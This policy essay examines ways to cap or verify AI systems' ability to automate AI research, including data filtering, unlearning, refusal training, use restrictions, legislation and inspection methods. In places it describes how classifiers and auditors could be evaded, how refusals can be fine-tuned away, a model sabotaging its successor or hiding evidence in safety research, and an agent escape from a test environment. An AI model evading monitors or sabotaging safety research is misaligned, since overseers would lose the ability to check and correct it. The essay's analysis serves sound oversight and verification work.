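Correlations between test scores across models show roughly how much the skills overlap. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Benchmarks from different fields, such as maths and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79). *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reviews an older comparison of 591 models on twelve tests, which also found an average correlation of 0.73.

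There is less evidence on AI research itself. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests agents on interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. Overall scores have a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general intelligence index, but only four models were compared, so 0.80 means that the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. The correlation is 0.40 for two of the component skills.

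Research judgement may be a partly separate skill from general ability. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that ten models' skill at predicting the results of six experiments correlated only 0.51 with general capability. The correlation rose to 0.86 without GPT-6.2 Astra, which predicted worse than its general score would suggest, so this evidence rests largely on one model and is weak support for a treaty. The ability to generate ideas looks less separate, since *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.78 between creativity and coding across 69 models.

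The high correlations probably overstate how closely these skills go together because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. In *APTBench* (2025), however, scores on general tests of knowledge, maths and short coding problems correlate weakly, and mostly negatively, with scores on longer tasks for agents. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 90% of the variation in five core benchmarks, but reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge.

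Correlations also reflect what developers choose to work on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons that models improve at everything together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a developer can't raise one without raising the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. In that case, a cap would change what developers pay for, and the correlations should weaken.

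Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent view. After general ability, the next largest pattern in the scores is strength at agentic tasks combined with weakness at vision and advanced maths, a profile typical of several Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this didn't automatically make the models good at the other skills. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a strong medical or legal model that is weak at AI research, but much less so for anyone who wants a strong coding model with the same weakness, because AI research relies so heavily on agentic coding.

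### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. Developers train a model in stages, beginning with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. They measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unwanted material has to be filtered out before pretraining begins, so filtering can be used on Model B's successor but not on Model B, which has already been trained.

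Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this with medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They built a small classifier to mark medical tokens and hid those tokens from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. When they removed whole documents instead of single tokens, it needed only about 30 times as much. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions. It got slightly worse at biology, which borders on medicine, but not noticeably worse at other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which matters because frontier models are far larger.

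O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They saw no loss of unrelated ability, and the filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

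These results are good, but they probably carry over only partly to AI research. Both experiments concern an outsider who obtains a model and tries to misuse it. Under a capability cap, the likely violator is the developer, which still has the original data and a great deal of compute. The 300 million tokens in the biology test are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train the models originally. A laboratory could use a hundred times as many tokens to restore an ability and still need far fewer than it would to train a new model.

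AI research also shares most of its vocabulary with software and statistics, whereas medicine has its own. A filter strict enough to remove all code for training neural networks would also remove the code that radiologists use to train a tumour detector. Filters make many such mistakes even in biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier from O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous text, more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

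O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. This further weakness matters even more in AI research, because a laboratory can give its agents the textbooks, papers and code that the filter removed.

Shilov and colleagues tested a variant that is less sensitive to labelling mistakes. They trained a small model so that text labelled as biology changed only a reserved set of parameters, then set those parameters to zero at the end. Restoring the knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after strict filtering, and the method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. A laboratory could evade a treaty that relied on this method simply by keeping a copy of the complete model before the last step.

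### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model, so it could in principle rescue Model B. Xie, Teng and colleagues tested unlearning on coding, which is much closer to AI research than biology is, in *Reveal and Release* (2025). They had an open model with 8 billion parameters write its own answers to programming problems, trained a small add-on module on those answers, and subtracted the module from the model's parameters. To limit the damage, they also added a module trained on maths.

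| Method | Basic Python problems solved | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 69% | 74% |
| RMU, which scrambles how the model represents the unwanted subject | 21% | 75% |
| Ext-Sub, an earlier subtraction method | 7% | 55% |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.3% | 65% |

One method almost eliminated the model's coding ability but lowered its maths score by nine percentage points. Another, RMU, didn't lower the maths score but left the model able to solve a fifth of the programming problems. School maths is an easy test, so harder reasoning may have suffered more. The experiment also tested removing coding while keeping maths, whereas a company trying to comply with a cap would need to remove AI research ability while keeping coding.

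Abilities removed this way also tend to come back quickly. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, and the gap widened as models grew. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a sensible standard for complete removal: restoring an ability should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. It adds that researchers dispute whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge. Coding ability might return even faster than medical knowledge because the reasoning it relies on stays in place, but the medical experiments don't show whether it would.

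### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training leaves the ability in place. The developer trains the model on many examples of forbidden requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with normal answers, until it learns to tell the two kinds of request apart. If it does so accurately, it loses little that customers want.

Filtered models don't always refuse the right questions. Rathi and Radford trained their medical models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine. Separating frontier AI research from a radiologist's machine learning would require a similarly fine distinction.

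Users can get round refusals with clever prompts or a little fine-tuning, and a laboratory that owns the parameters can fine-tune as much as it likes. Inspectors who fine-tuned the model in their tests should find its research ability intact. So refusal training may help enforce a rule on how customers use a model, but it doesn't bring the model under a capability cap. Scher lists filtering, unlearning and refusal training as possible ways to qualify a model for an allowlist, but thinks all of them currently have significant robustness problems.

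### Limiting code to 5% of the training data

Scher also describes a rule that would take effect earlier, though only as an illustration. No more than 5% of a model's training data could be coding tokens, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on AI research benchmarks. Inspectors would identify the training data, classify it as code or not, and test the model. Scher warns that nobody can yet put a reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

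A 5% limit on code's share of training data is well below normal practice. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual share at 10–30%, and 19.9% of documents in the standard mixture in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) contained code. If a laboratory trains on 10 trillion tokens, going from 20% to 5% cuts its code from 2 trillion tokens to 500 billion. But if the laboratory expands the training set to 40 trillion tokens, 5% is 2 trillion again. Limiting the number of code tokens instead of their share would prevent this.

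A commercial coding assistant would get worse if it were trained on less code. Zhao and colleagues trained models with and without standalone programs in the data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The models trained without the programs scored substantially lower on every programming benchmark. A model trained on 5% code would presumably score somewhere in between.

Later training could restore some of the lost ability. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that an open model with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, after fine-tuning on about 313,000 worked examples. That model had already specialised in code, so the result shows how much skill developers can add after pretraining, but not whether they could do the same for a model pretrained without code.

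More relevant evidence comes from *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which describes a model with 13 billion parameters pretrained on text from before 1931, when there were no computer programs. Given a few examples of Python, such models write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples, though they improve slowly as they get larger. For *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer called ricdomolm fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of agents fixing software. It then solved 4.5% of the bugs in a subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 5.75% for a twin model pretrained on the modern web.

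Both scores are far too low for a commercial product, and the gap might be wider between stronger models. But the records contain at most about 6.6 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the model's training data. A model pretrained without any programs nearly caught up with its counterpart while staying within a 5% limit.

Training on maths can probably also make up for some of the missing code. Zhao and colleagues found that including maths in the training data raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37%, but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17% and held back broader reasoning. Standalone code did not improve general reasoning, and it lowered scores on difficult maths because it took up room in a fixed training budget. A laboratory that obeyed the 5% rule could replace the missing code with maths and get a model that is worse at ordinary coding but better at maths.

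Other studies found larger benefits from training on code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) estimates that models reason best in ordinary language when 15–25% of their training data is code. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on code, or on code mixed with text, gave the best results on 64% of language tasks. The effects also vary by task. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models trained on more code did worse at physical common sense and better at some social reasoning.

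Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from documents that mix code with explanation, such as worked problems, which they left in the training data throughout. The rule's effect would therefore depend heavily on its legal definition of a coding token. If the definition covered only standalone programs, the rule might do little harm to general reasoning, but models could still learn programming from tutorials. If it also covered mixed documents, the rule would remove a lot of scientific and financial material.

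The benchmark ceiling would have to provide most of the restriction, and it would probably hurt the coding assistant more than the 5% limit would. Professional programmers buy many of the same models that AI companies use on their own training code. An assistant too weak to speed up a training script would probably also be bad at speeding up a database. The company could keep selling an assistant that scored just under the ceiling, but couldn't keep improving it.

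### Whether a research cap is a cap on general AI

Critics of a capability cap can argue that it would limit general AI whatever its text said. Research ability mostly rises with general coding ability, and a determined developer can undo every known method of removing research ability, so inspectors would have to treat any sufficiently able general model as an AI researcher. This argument seems right at present for models that write code and act as agents, but it is weaker for other kinds of AI.

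Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes limits on AI training in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. The limits would apply to a model only if its training run exceeds a FLOP threshold and its developer aims to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research, chip design or other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still sell AI for cancer screening, forecasting, policy advice or teaching, so they would have less reason to cheat. Only a handful could afford training runs large enough to need close supervision.

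This works best for systems that were never general, such as a program that reads scans. A policy adviser that can analyse data and write code is much closer to a researcher. Forethought acknowledges that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, and a reader commenting on the proposal asks where the line would be. The proposal's answer is that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of it. That comparison is persuasive inside one country, where a court can question employees and read their messages to establish what a company intended, but two rival governments have no such court.

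Negotiators could instead set the cap above today's products. Hospitals and programmers would keep the tools they have now and lose only future improvements. But today's models already speed up AI research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, where progress was about twice as fast as before. A cap above the level of those models would leave that acceleration in place and could at most prevent more. A higher cap would allow better products but take effect later.

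Some supporters would be content with a cap on general ability. Scher writes about verifying an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, under which companies could keep serving existing models but could not develop more capable ones. Someone who wants such a halt will be glad that research ability is hard to separate from general ability. IFP has much more to lose if they can't be separated, because it wants to pace automated research while speeding up the spread of useful AI.

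## What would a limit on using AI for AI research forbid?

Nobody can yet reliably remove research ability from a general model, so governments might instead restrict how its owner uses it. The mildest rule would only require a report, while the strictest would require the imagined laboratory to switch off every AI assistant.

### Reports and approvals

A duty to report AI use would not restrict that use by itself. A researcher testing whether the order of training data matters could still have AI agents write and run forty small experiments, but the laboratory would later have to tell a regulator how much of the work AI did. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a US bill, would let federal evaluators ask companies for such figures, including estimates of the work AI completed without human review, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. Negotiators would need a baseline like this before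 they could set a stricter limit.

A stricter rule would require a person to approve each consequential step. Agents could still write all forty experiments, but none would start until someone approved it. The researcher would lose the work that agents can do unattended on nights and weekends, and would spend much of the day reading requests.

The demand for approval goes back at least to 2024, when scientists from several countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their statement proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". Requiring assistance is stricter than requiring approval, because a person can approve an experiment without helping with it. Read literally, the statement would rule out full automation even if a person approved every step.

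A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at American and Chinese institutions, including Fudan and Tsinghua universities. They don't define approval either, and their recommendations don't require it for each step. They recommend that developers understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the training and testing, and that developers have tools to detect agents misusing compute, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. They also want companies to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks and to protect their software from theft.

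Clymer and colleagues want the first two measures in place by the time agents do most internal research. They say a laboratory has reached that point when it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. They offer this threshold as a shared goal, not a trigger for action.

Moving from approval towards understanding seems sensible, because a person can't properly check every run as the number grows. If checking a run takes ten minutes, checking 40 takes six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day. If agents propose 400 runs, the same time allows one minute for each. A person could approve a whole batch at once, but would then be approving a plan and not the individual experiments. Another AI could summarise the requests, but Clymer and colleagues warn developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling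 reason to trust it, and relying on AI summaries raises the same problem.

Approval probably matters most for the few decisions that use a lot of compute. A laboratory starts only a few training runs as large as Model B's each year, so people have time to study each one. A rule requiring approval only above a set amount of compute would be workable, but the small experiments that produce the improvements would continue without approval.

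### Tasks kept for people

An agreement could also reserve some tasks for people. IFP divides research into three kinds of work: engineering, such as coding and debugging; devising and running experiments; and strategy, such as setting a team's direction and dividing up its work. A rule might let AI do the engineering but require people to choose the experiments and set the strategy. The researcher would then decide which orderings of the data to test, have an agent write the code within the hour, and interpret the results without AI.

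A rule that let AI write code but not suggest ideas would be fairly close to how Anthropic's staff worked in the spring of 2026, when Claude wrote most of the code but was still poor at choosing goals. Such a rule would restrict little at first and more as the models' judgement improved. The opposite rule, under which AI could suggest ideas but not write code, would immediately leave the researcher with a week of programming to do by hand.

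Permitted and forbidden tasks would often occur in the same conversation. For example, when a researcher asks an agent why a run failed, a good answer usually includes what to try next.

### Older models only

An agreement could instead limit which models may be used for AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the employees' statement, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes that companies use a model for AI research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. The group writes mainly about American law but considers its proposals promising for an international agreement too. It calls the proposals tentative and has examined this one in less depth than those on dividing up compute.

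Suppose the laboratory finishes Model B on 1 January. It may sell Model B that day and use it to answer customers' emails, but its researchers carry on with Model A until 1 October, when Model B is nine months old. If the laboratory has finished Model C by then, its researchers have to wait until that model is nine months old too. The permitted level of ability keeps rising, nine months behind the laboratory's newest models.

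The researcher's day would change less than under the other limits. Agents would still write code and start runs, including at night, but less well. In METR's pilot, people worked nearly twice as fast with the newer of its two models, which gives a rough idea of the difference.

The AI Futures Project counts protection against sabotage among the rule's advantages. A model with goals of its own might try to shape its successor to share them. It could corrupt the successor's training data, falsify a safety experiment, or fail to report another system's bad behaviour, all of which Clymer and colleagues list as risks. Under the rule, a newly capable model couldn't work on its successor for nine months. The company and outside testers could study it during that time, although the rule doesn't require them to.

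The rule would probably also mean that the public got each model before the company's own researchers could use it. Companies now do the reverse. If a new model can't be used for research for nine months, its owner has a good reason to sell it, and governments and other institutions get time to react before it speeds up research. But the nine months start when training ends, so a company could wait until October and then use Model B for research without ever having released it. Counting from the release date would prevent this, but would also push companies to release models that they consider unsafe.

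The rule also has more effect when progress is faster. If time horizons double every T months, a model that is L months old has a horizon 2^(−L/T) times that of the best model. If L is nine months and horizons double every seven months, researchers could use models with about two fifths of the best horizon. This falls to about a fifth if the doubling time is four months, and to less than a twentieth if it is two months. Someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate should therefore expect the rule to have little effect, and the AI Futures Project hopes this will make it acceptable to sceptics.

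The group also describes a variant with a capability ceiling, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers could use any model below the ceiling, however new, and none above it. The ceiling could rise over time or stay fixed. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could feasibly adopt a fixed ceiling on its own only if the ceiling were fairly high, presumably because a low one would let other countries pull ahead.

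Both versions are use restrictions, because the laboratory can keep Model B and continue selling it. The date or score only determines whether Model B may help with AI research. A date is much easier to establish than a score. If the ceiling fell within the error range of a model's score, it would be unclear whether the model exceeded it, whereas the end date of a training run is in the company's records.

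The choice between a date and a ceiling would matter a great deal to rival countries. China would presumably prefer a ceiling, and the United States a date. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months. Under a nine-month rule, a Chinese laboratory that relied on its own models would do its research with systems 13 to 17 months behind the best American one. Under a ceiling, both countries could use models up to the same level, and the country behind would lose nothing until its own models reached that level.

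"Finished training" also needs a definition, because companies keep adjusting models after release. If every adjustment restarted the waiting period, a laboratory that fixed a dangerous flaw in Model A would lose nine months of research use, but if no adjustment did, it could keep improving Model A without changing the date on which training officially finished. The July text of a US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), addresses a similar problem by counting later fine-tuning toward a model's total training compute. A treaty could restart the waiting period once later training passed a set share of the original training.

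### No AI assistance at all

The AI Futures Project mentions a ban on any AI assistance as the extreme case. Under such a ban, the researcher would have to write the code for all forty runs by hand. The ban would cover only AI assistance, so the runs themselves would stay legal. People could still train models, run them and study what they do.

Such a ban therefore has to distinguish experiments on AI from the use of AI to conduct them. It also needs a threshold below which AI assistance is allowed, because hardly anyone who worries about runaway research is concerned about code completion, search summaries or machine translation of papers.

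### Work that is hard to classify

Every rule stricter than a reporting requirement depends on deciding what counts as AI research. Under the older-models rule, auditors would have to judge from a model's activity whether it was conducting or assisting such research. The AI Futures Project thinks this "seems doable with some iteration". Giving auditors access to that activity is a separate inspection problem, but some cases would be hard to judge even with a complete transcript.

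When a coding assistant repairs a crashed training script at an AI laboratory, it clearly assists AI research. At a hospital, the same repair to the same script might help a radiologist train a tumour detector. Because the code can be identical in both cases, a rule would do better to depend on the project it serves. The rule could cover only work towards models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as the 10^26 operations in the FRONTIER Act. That would exempt the radiologist, but also a programmer elsewhere who uses the newest model to speed up a free software library that every AI laboratory then downloads.

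IFP includes chip design and manufacturing among the skills relevant to automating AI research. Better chips increase the available compute, C, but not algorithmic efficiency, A. A rule limited to AI laboratories would miss the separate companies that design many of these chips, and a rule that included those companies could affect chips for phones and cars. If the agreement also capped compute in H100-equivalents, faster chips would count for more towards the cap, so there would be much less need to restrict their design.

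A limit on using AI for AI research should cover synthetic data, which is text, problems or solutions that one model writes for training another. An ordinary definition of research might leave it out, because a model that writes a million solved maths problems tests no hypothesis and runs no experiment. But Clymer and colleagues describe a loop in which models generate training data, learn from it and get better at generating more, which could improve them quickly without any new algorithm. They also point out that an agent could use such data to plant dangerous knowledge or goals in another model.

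If the older-models rule covered all AI-written data, it would ban reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because a model in training is less than nine months old. The rule would therefore need an exception for attempts that a model produces for its own training. Developers also use separate models to grade those attempts, and the rule could reasonably require the graders to be at least nine months old.

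Outside companies complicate this further. One of them could generate data with the newest model and sell it back to the laboratory, or the laboratory could train on its customers' conversations. For its compute rules, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. A limit on using AI for AI research would need the same promises.

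### Exempting safety research

A rule that barred safety researchers from using the best models could delay work that might make faster progress safe. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring. The exemptions for testing and monitoring are fairly easy to defend, because nobody can test a model without running it, and a company may need its best model to monitor agents that are nearly as capable.

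Safety research is harder to exempt because it often improves capability as well. For example, a researcher might use Model B to develop a training method that makes models admit when they are unsure and check their own work. The resulting model would mislead people less often, but it would also be better at programming and AI research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability in this way, and companies know far more about their projects than a regulator does. The group would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

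An exemption for safety research would also weaken the protection against sabotage. A model with bad goals could do the most damage in safety research, by hiding evidence about itself, and the exemption would let the newest and least-studied models do this work. This seems a stronger objection than the difficulty of classifying research, at least for experiments used to judge whether a model is safe. It is weaker where people can easily check the results.

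The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid the classification problem by exempting only work that companies publish. A company would set aside some of its compute for open safety research and could use AI freely there, but not for safety research anywhere else. Auditors would check whether the company had published the work, and would not have to decide whether it was about safety. A company that did capability research under this exemption would pay for all the compute and share the benefits with its competitors.

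If companies had to publish every line of code, they would keep their production systems out of safety experiments, and the results might not apply to those systems. The group would allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for further exceptions, and auditors with access to the full records would make sure that any gains in capability were published. The group also considers an alternative without publication, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's main models.

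Under an international agreement, publishing research would remove the private reward for disguised capability research, but a published method that makes training more efficient would still speed up every laboratory that adopts it. The AI Futures Project still favours more openness internationally, and in an earlier plan it proposed that countries make all AI research public. It reasons that openness makes cheating easier to notice and capability research less profitable.

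### What the law reaches inside companies

A limit on using AI for AI research would make some of that research illegal. Current laws that apply to work inside AI companies consist almost entirely of duties to assess risks and report them, and a company that only has a duty to report may continue the work once it has reported.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier AI companies to publish risk management frameworks that cover internally deployed models. IFP notes that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that its agents had escaped a test environment in July. SB 53 protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger, which could include automated research. A federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, contains similar duties, including a framework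 covering decisions about internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models. These apply mainly once a company puts a model on the market, and the Act excludes research and development before then. Companies with the most capable models have to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The Act does not limit the use of models for AI research.

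The FRONTIER Act is still a bill and has changed since July. The July text defines deployment as making a model available to third parties and treats internal use separately. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether to use a model internally. A company that wrote a use restriction into its framework would be legally bound by it, though it could change the framework and publish a justification within 30 days.

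The July version also contained a real limit on use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. But the bill defines catastrophic risk by possible harm, such as a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so very fast AI research would not by itself be grounds for an order.

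The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would still let the government block dangerous models, and unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would limit release but not research.

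The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a use restriction. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the discussion draft, government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, could require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Center would have to define "meaningful", which the Beijing statement and the workshop that followed it did not do. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

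## How could inspectors check what models are used for?

However governments worded a limit on using AI in AI research, inspectors would have to examine what people ask a model, what it answers, and what code and experiments follow. They can tell from chip counts or power use that a laboratory is busy, but not whether its agents are inventing a training method or answering customers' emails.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for finding secret projects, monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, checking what known chips are doing, and stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are most likely to find secret projects, and that automated checks on prompts, outputs and code are the best way to monitor declared organisations. Scher assumes a treaty that bans certain research, whether people or AI do it. A rule that lets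 people do the research but limits their use of AI is harder to check, because inspectors also have to find out who or what did the work.

### Prompts and answers

Many AI companies already run classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, on their models' inputs and outputs to catch forbidden uses. Under a use restriction, classifiers would also check for AI research. They would process every prompt, answer and record of an agent's tool use, and inspectors would normally read only what was flagged. A flagged conversation can be strong evidence of a violation because it contains both the request and the help, but an unflagged one is much weaker evidence of compliance because users and models can disguise what they are doing.

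Suppose the imagined laboratory is allowed to sell Model B but not to use it for AI research, and Model B handles 5 million requests a day. In one request, an engineer asks it to speed up a script that loads and shuffles records. The engineer has renamed the files so that the script seems to belong to a film recommendation service. The classifier flags the request anyway because the script splits long documents into tokens, which a film service rarely needs to do.

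The flag goes to a slower and more capable AI reviewer, which reads the whole session and the code connected to the script. It finds that the script feeds a program for training language models, and passes the case to a human auditor with a short explanation. The conversation alone can't show whether the laboratory broke the rule, so the auditor looks up which chips ran the script and where the output went. If the output became training data for Model C, the laboratory has broken the rule. If it went to a hospital project that sorts medical notes, the auditor closes the case.

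Suppose 500 of the day's requests break the rule and the classifier catches 90% of them. The AI reviewer passes on 95% of the real violations it receives and 5% of the false alarms.

| Permitted requests wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real violations flagged | Cases that reach a human auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50,000 | 450 | about 2,930 |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 450 | about 680 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 450 | about 450 |

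Even with an error rate of 0.1%, more than nine in ten flags are false. If each case takes an auditor 15 minutes, 21 people would need a full working day to review 680 cases, and at an error rate of 1% about 92 people would be needed. A laboratory that broke no rules would generate 250 cases a day at the middle rate. The real numbers would probably be worse, because the table is calculated as if the AI reviewer's mistakes were independent of the classifier's, but a script that looks like AI research to one model will often look like it to another.

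Inspectors could review fewer requests by concentrating on those from the laboratory's own staff and agents, which are far more likely to break the rule. But the laboratory might then avoid review by sending its research requests through a customer's account.

### Code, experiments and training runs

An AI could also review a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. Inspectors would receive only findings that matter for compliance, for instance that a file contains a new training algorithm. Such a review covers work that never appeared in a monitored conversation, and would have immediately found the link between the engineer's script and the language model. But it misses code that the laboratory keeps elsewhere, and although it shows what a program does, it often can't show whether AI helped write it. A researcher who submits 10,000 lines in an hour almost certainly had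 help from AI, but if the researcher submits the same lines over two months, nobody can tell from the code whether AI helped.

According to Scher, two further difficulties are confirming from outside that the right review happens every time and ensuring that the reviewing AI is competent, is hard to trick and won't sabotage the inspection. Negotiators would be unwise to let Model B review its own laboratory.

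Inspectors could instead examine training runs for unfamiliar methods. The laboratory would submit the code for every run above an agreed size, and reviewers would compare its methods with those already known. Small experiments are easy to hide because they need few chips, but a discovery is most valuable in a large training run, which is much harder to hide. The laboratory's forty small tests might escape notice, but the resulting improvement could still appear in the code that trains Model C.

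An unfamiliar method is good evidence that someone has done new research. That is enough to open an investigation if the research itself is banned, but it proves little if the rule is only against AI assistance, because a person may have had the idea. Inspectors who look for unfamiliar methods will also miss discoveries that a country uses only in secret data centres, and they will find better training data harder to notice than a new algorithm.

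### Allowlists

With an allowlist, inspectors check the model instead of each request. Chips under the rule may run only approved models, so unexamined models are illegal by default. Inspectors could compare a hash of the running model with the hashes on the list. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code.

With this check, inspectors can establish which model ran without judging what counts as research. It would suit the proposal to keep new models out of research for nine months. For example, research machines could run Model A and customer machines could run Model B, and Model B would join the research list in October. The check does not show what anyone used an approved model for. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the MIRI researcher Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for forbidden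 work the hardest violation to detect, and inspectors would have to detect it to enforce a use restriction.

Chips also need a trustworthy way to prove which model they are running. The closest precedent Scher found is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, and that software has a poor record.

### People inside the laboratory

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor at an AI laboratory could attend meetings, ask why a group of chips is busy and follow up on flags from the classifiers. Many of the hard cases depend on what a project is for, which people are better able to find out than software. But an auditor sees only a small part of what thousands of agents write overnight, so a clean report is little evidence about the rest.

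*Article IX*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence, would put international auditors in selected organisations, including former AI laboratories. Inspectors could also interview researchers and monitor where they live and work, a power that a government could easily abuse.

Whistleblowers can reveal a project that inspectors did not know existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for reports of secret AI projects, perhaps with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors get one person's account and any documents that person could take. The documents can prove a violation, but a lack of reports is very weak evidence that no one is violating the agreement.

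Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but of uncertain effect, because they depend on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. Automation makes the programmes less effective by reducing the number of people who could report a violation, for example if AI agents let a laboratory do with 20 people what once took 500.

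### Proving that nothing happened

One conversation with a model can prove that a laboratory broke the rule, but to prove that it complied, the laboratory has to show that its records are complete and that the checks would have caught a violation. In Baker and colleagues' approach, inspectors first verify that a country's declared uses are legal, then that it has no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres.

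A company's experience of monitoring its own models is only a partial guide to how inspectors could check them. Scher expects that a company could easily add AI research to the uses its classifiers look for, but would find it very hard to prove to outsiders that the classifiers cover everything. The company controls the logs and knows which machines they come from. A Chinese inspector in California would have to make sure that staff don't switch the classifier off at night, and that no copy of Model B runs on machines that send no logs. More logs from the company would not help, because the company could have altered those too.

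Cankaya proposes a record that the company can't change afterwards. A device on the data centre's network links would send hashes of the traffic to the other country, while the data stayed in the building. Inspectors would later choose hashes at random, and the company would have to produce data that matched them. Inspectors could also recheck old records with better software, so a company that cheated would have to avoid detection by tools that didn't exist when it cheated.

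Random checks can establish a surprising amount. If a share p of the records breaks the rule and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records are violations, checking 300 at random gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's proposal, gives a rule of thumb: after n checks that find no violations, inspectors can be 95% sure that violations make up less than 3/n of the records. Ten thousand such checks lower the limit to 0.03%, regardless of the data centre's size.

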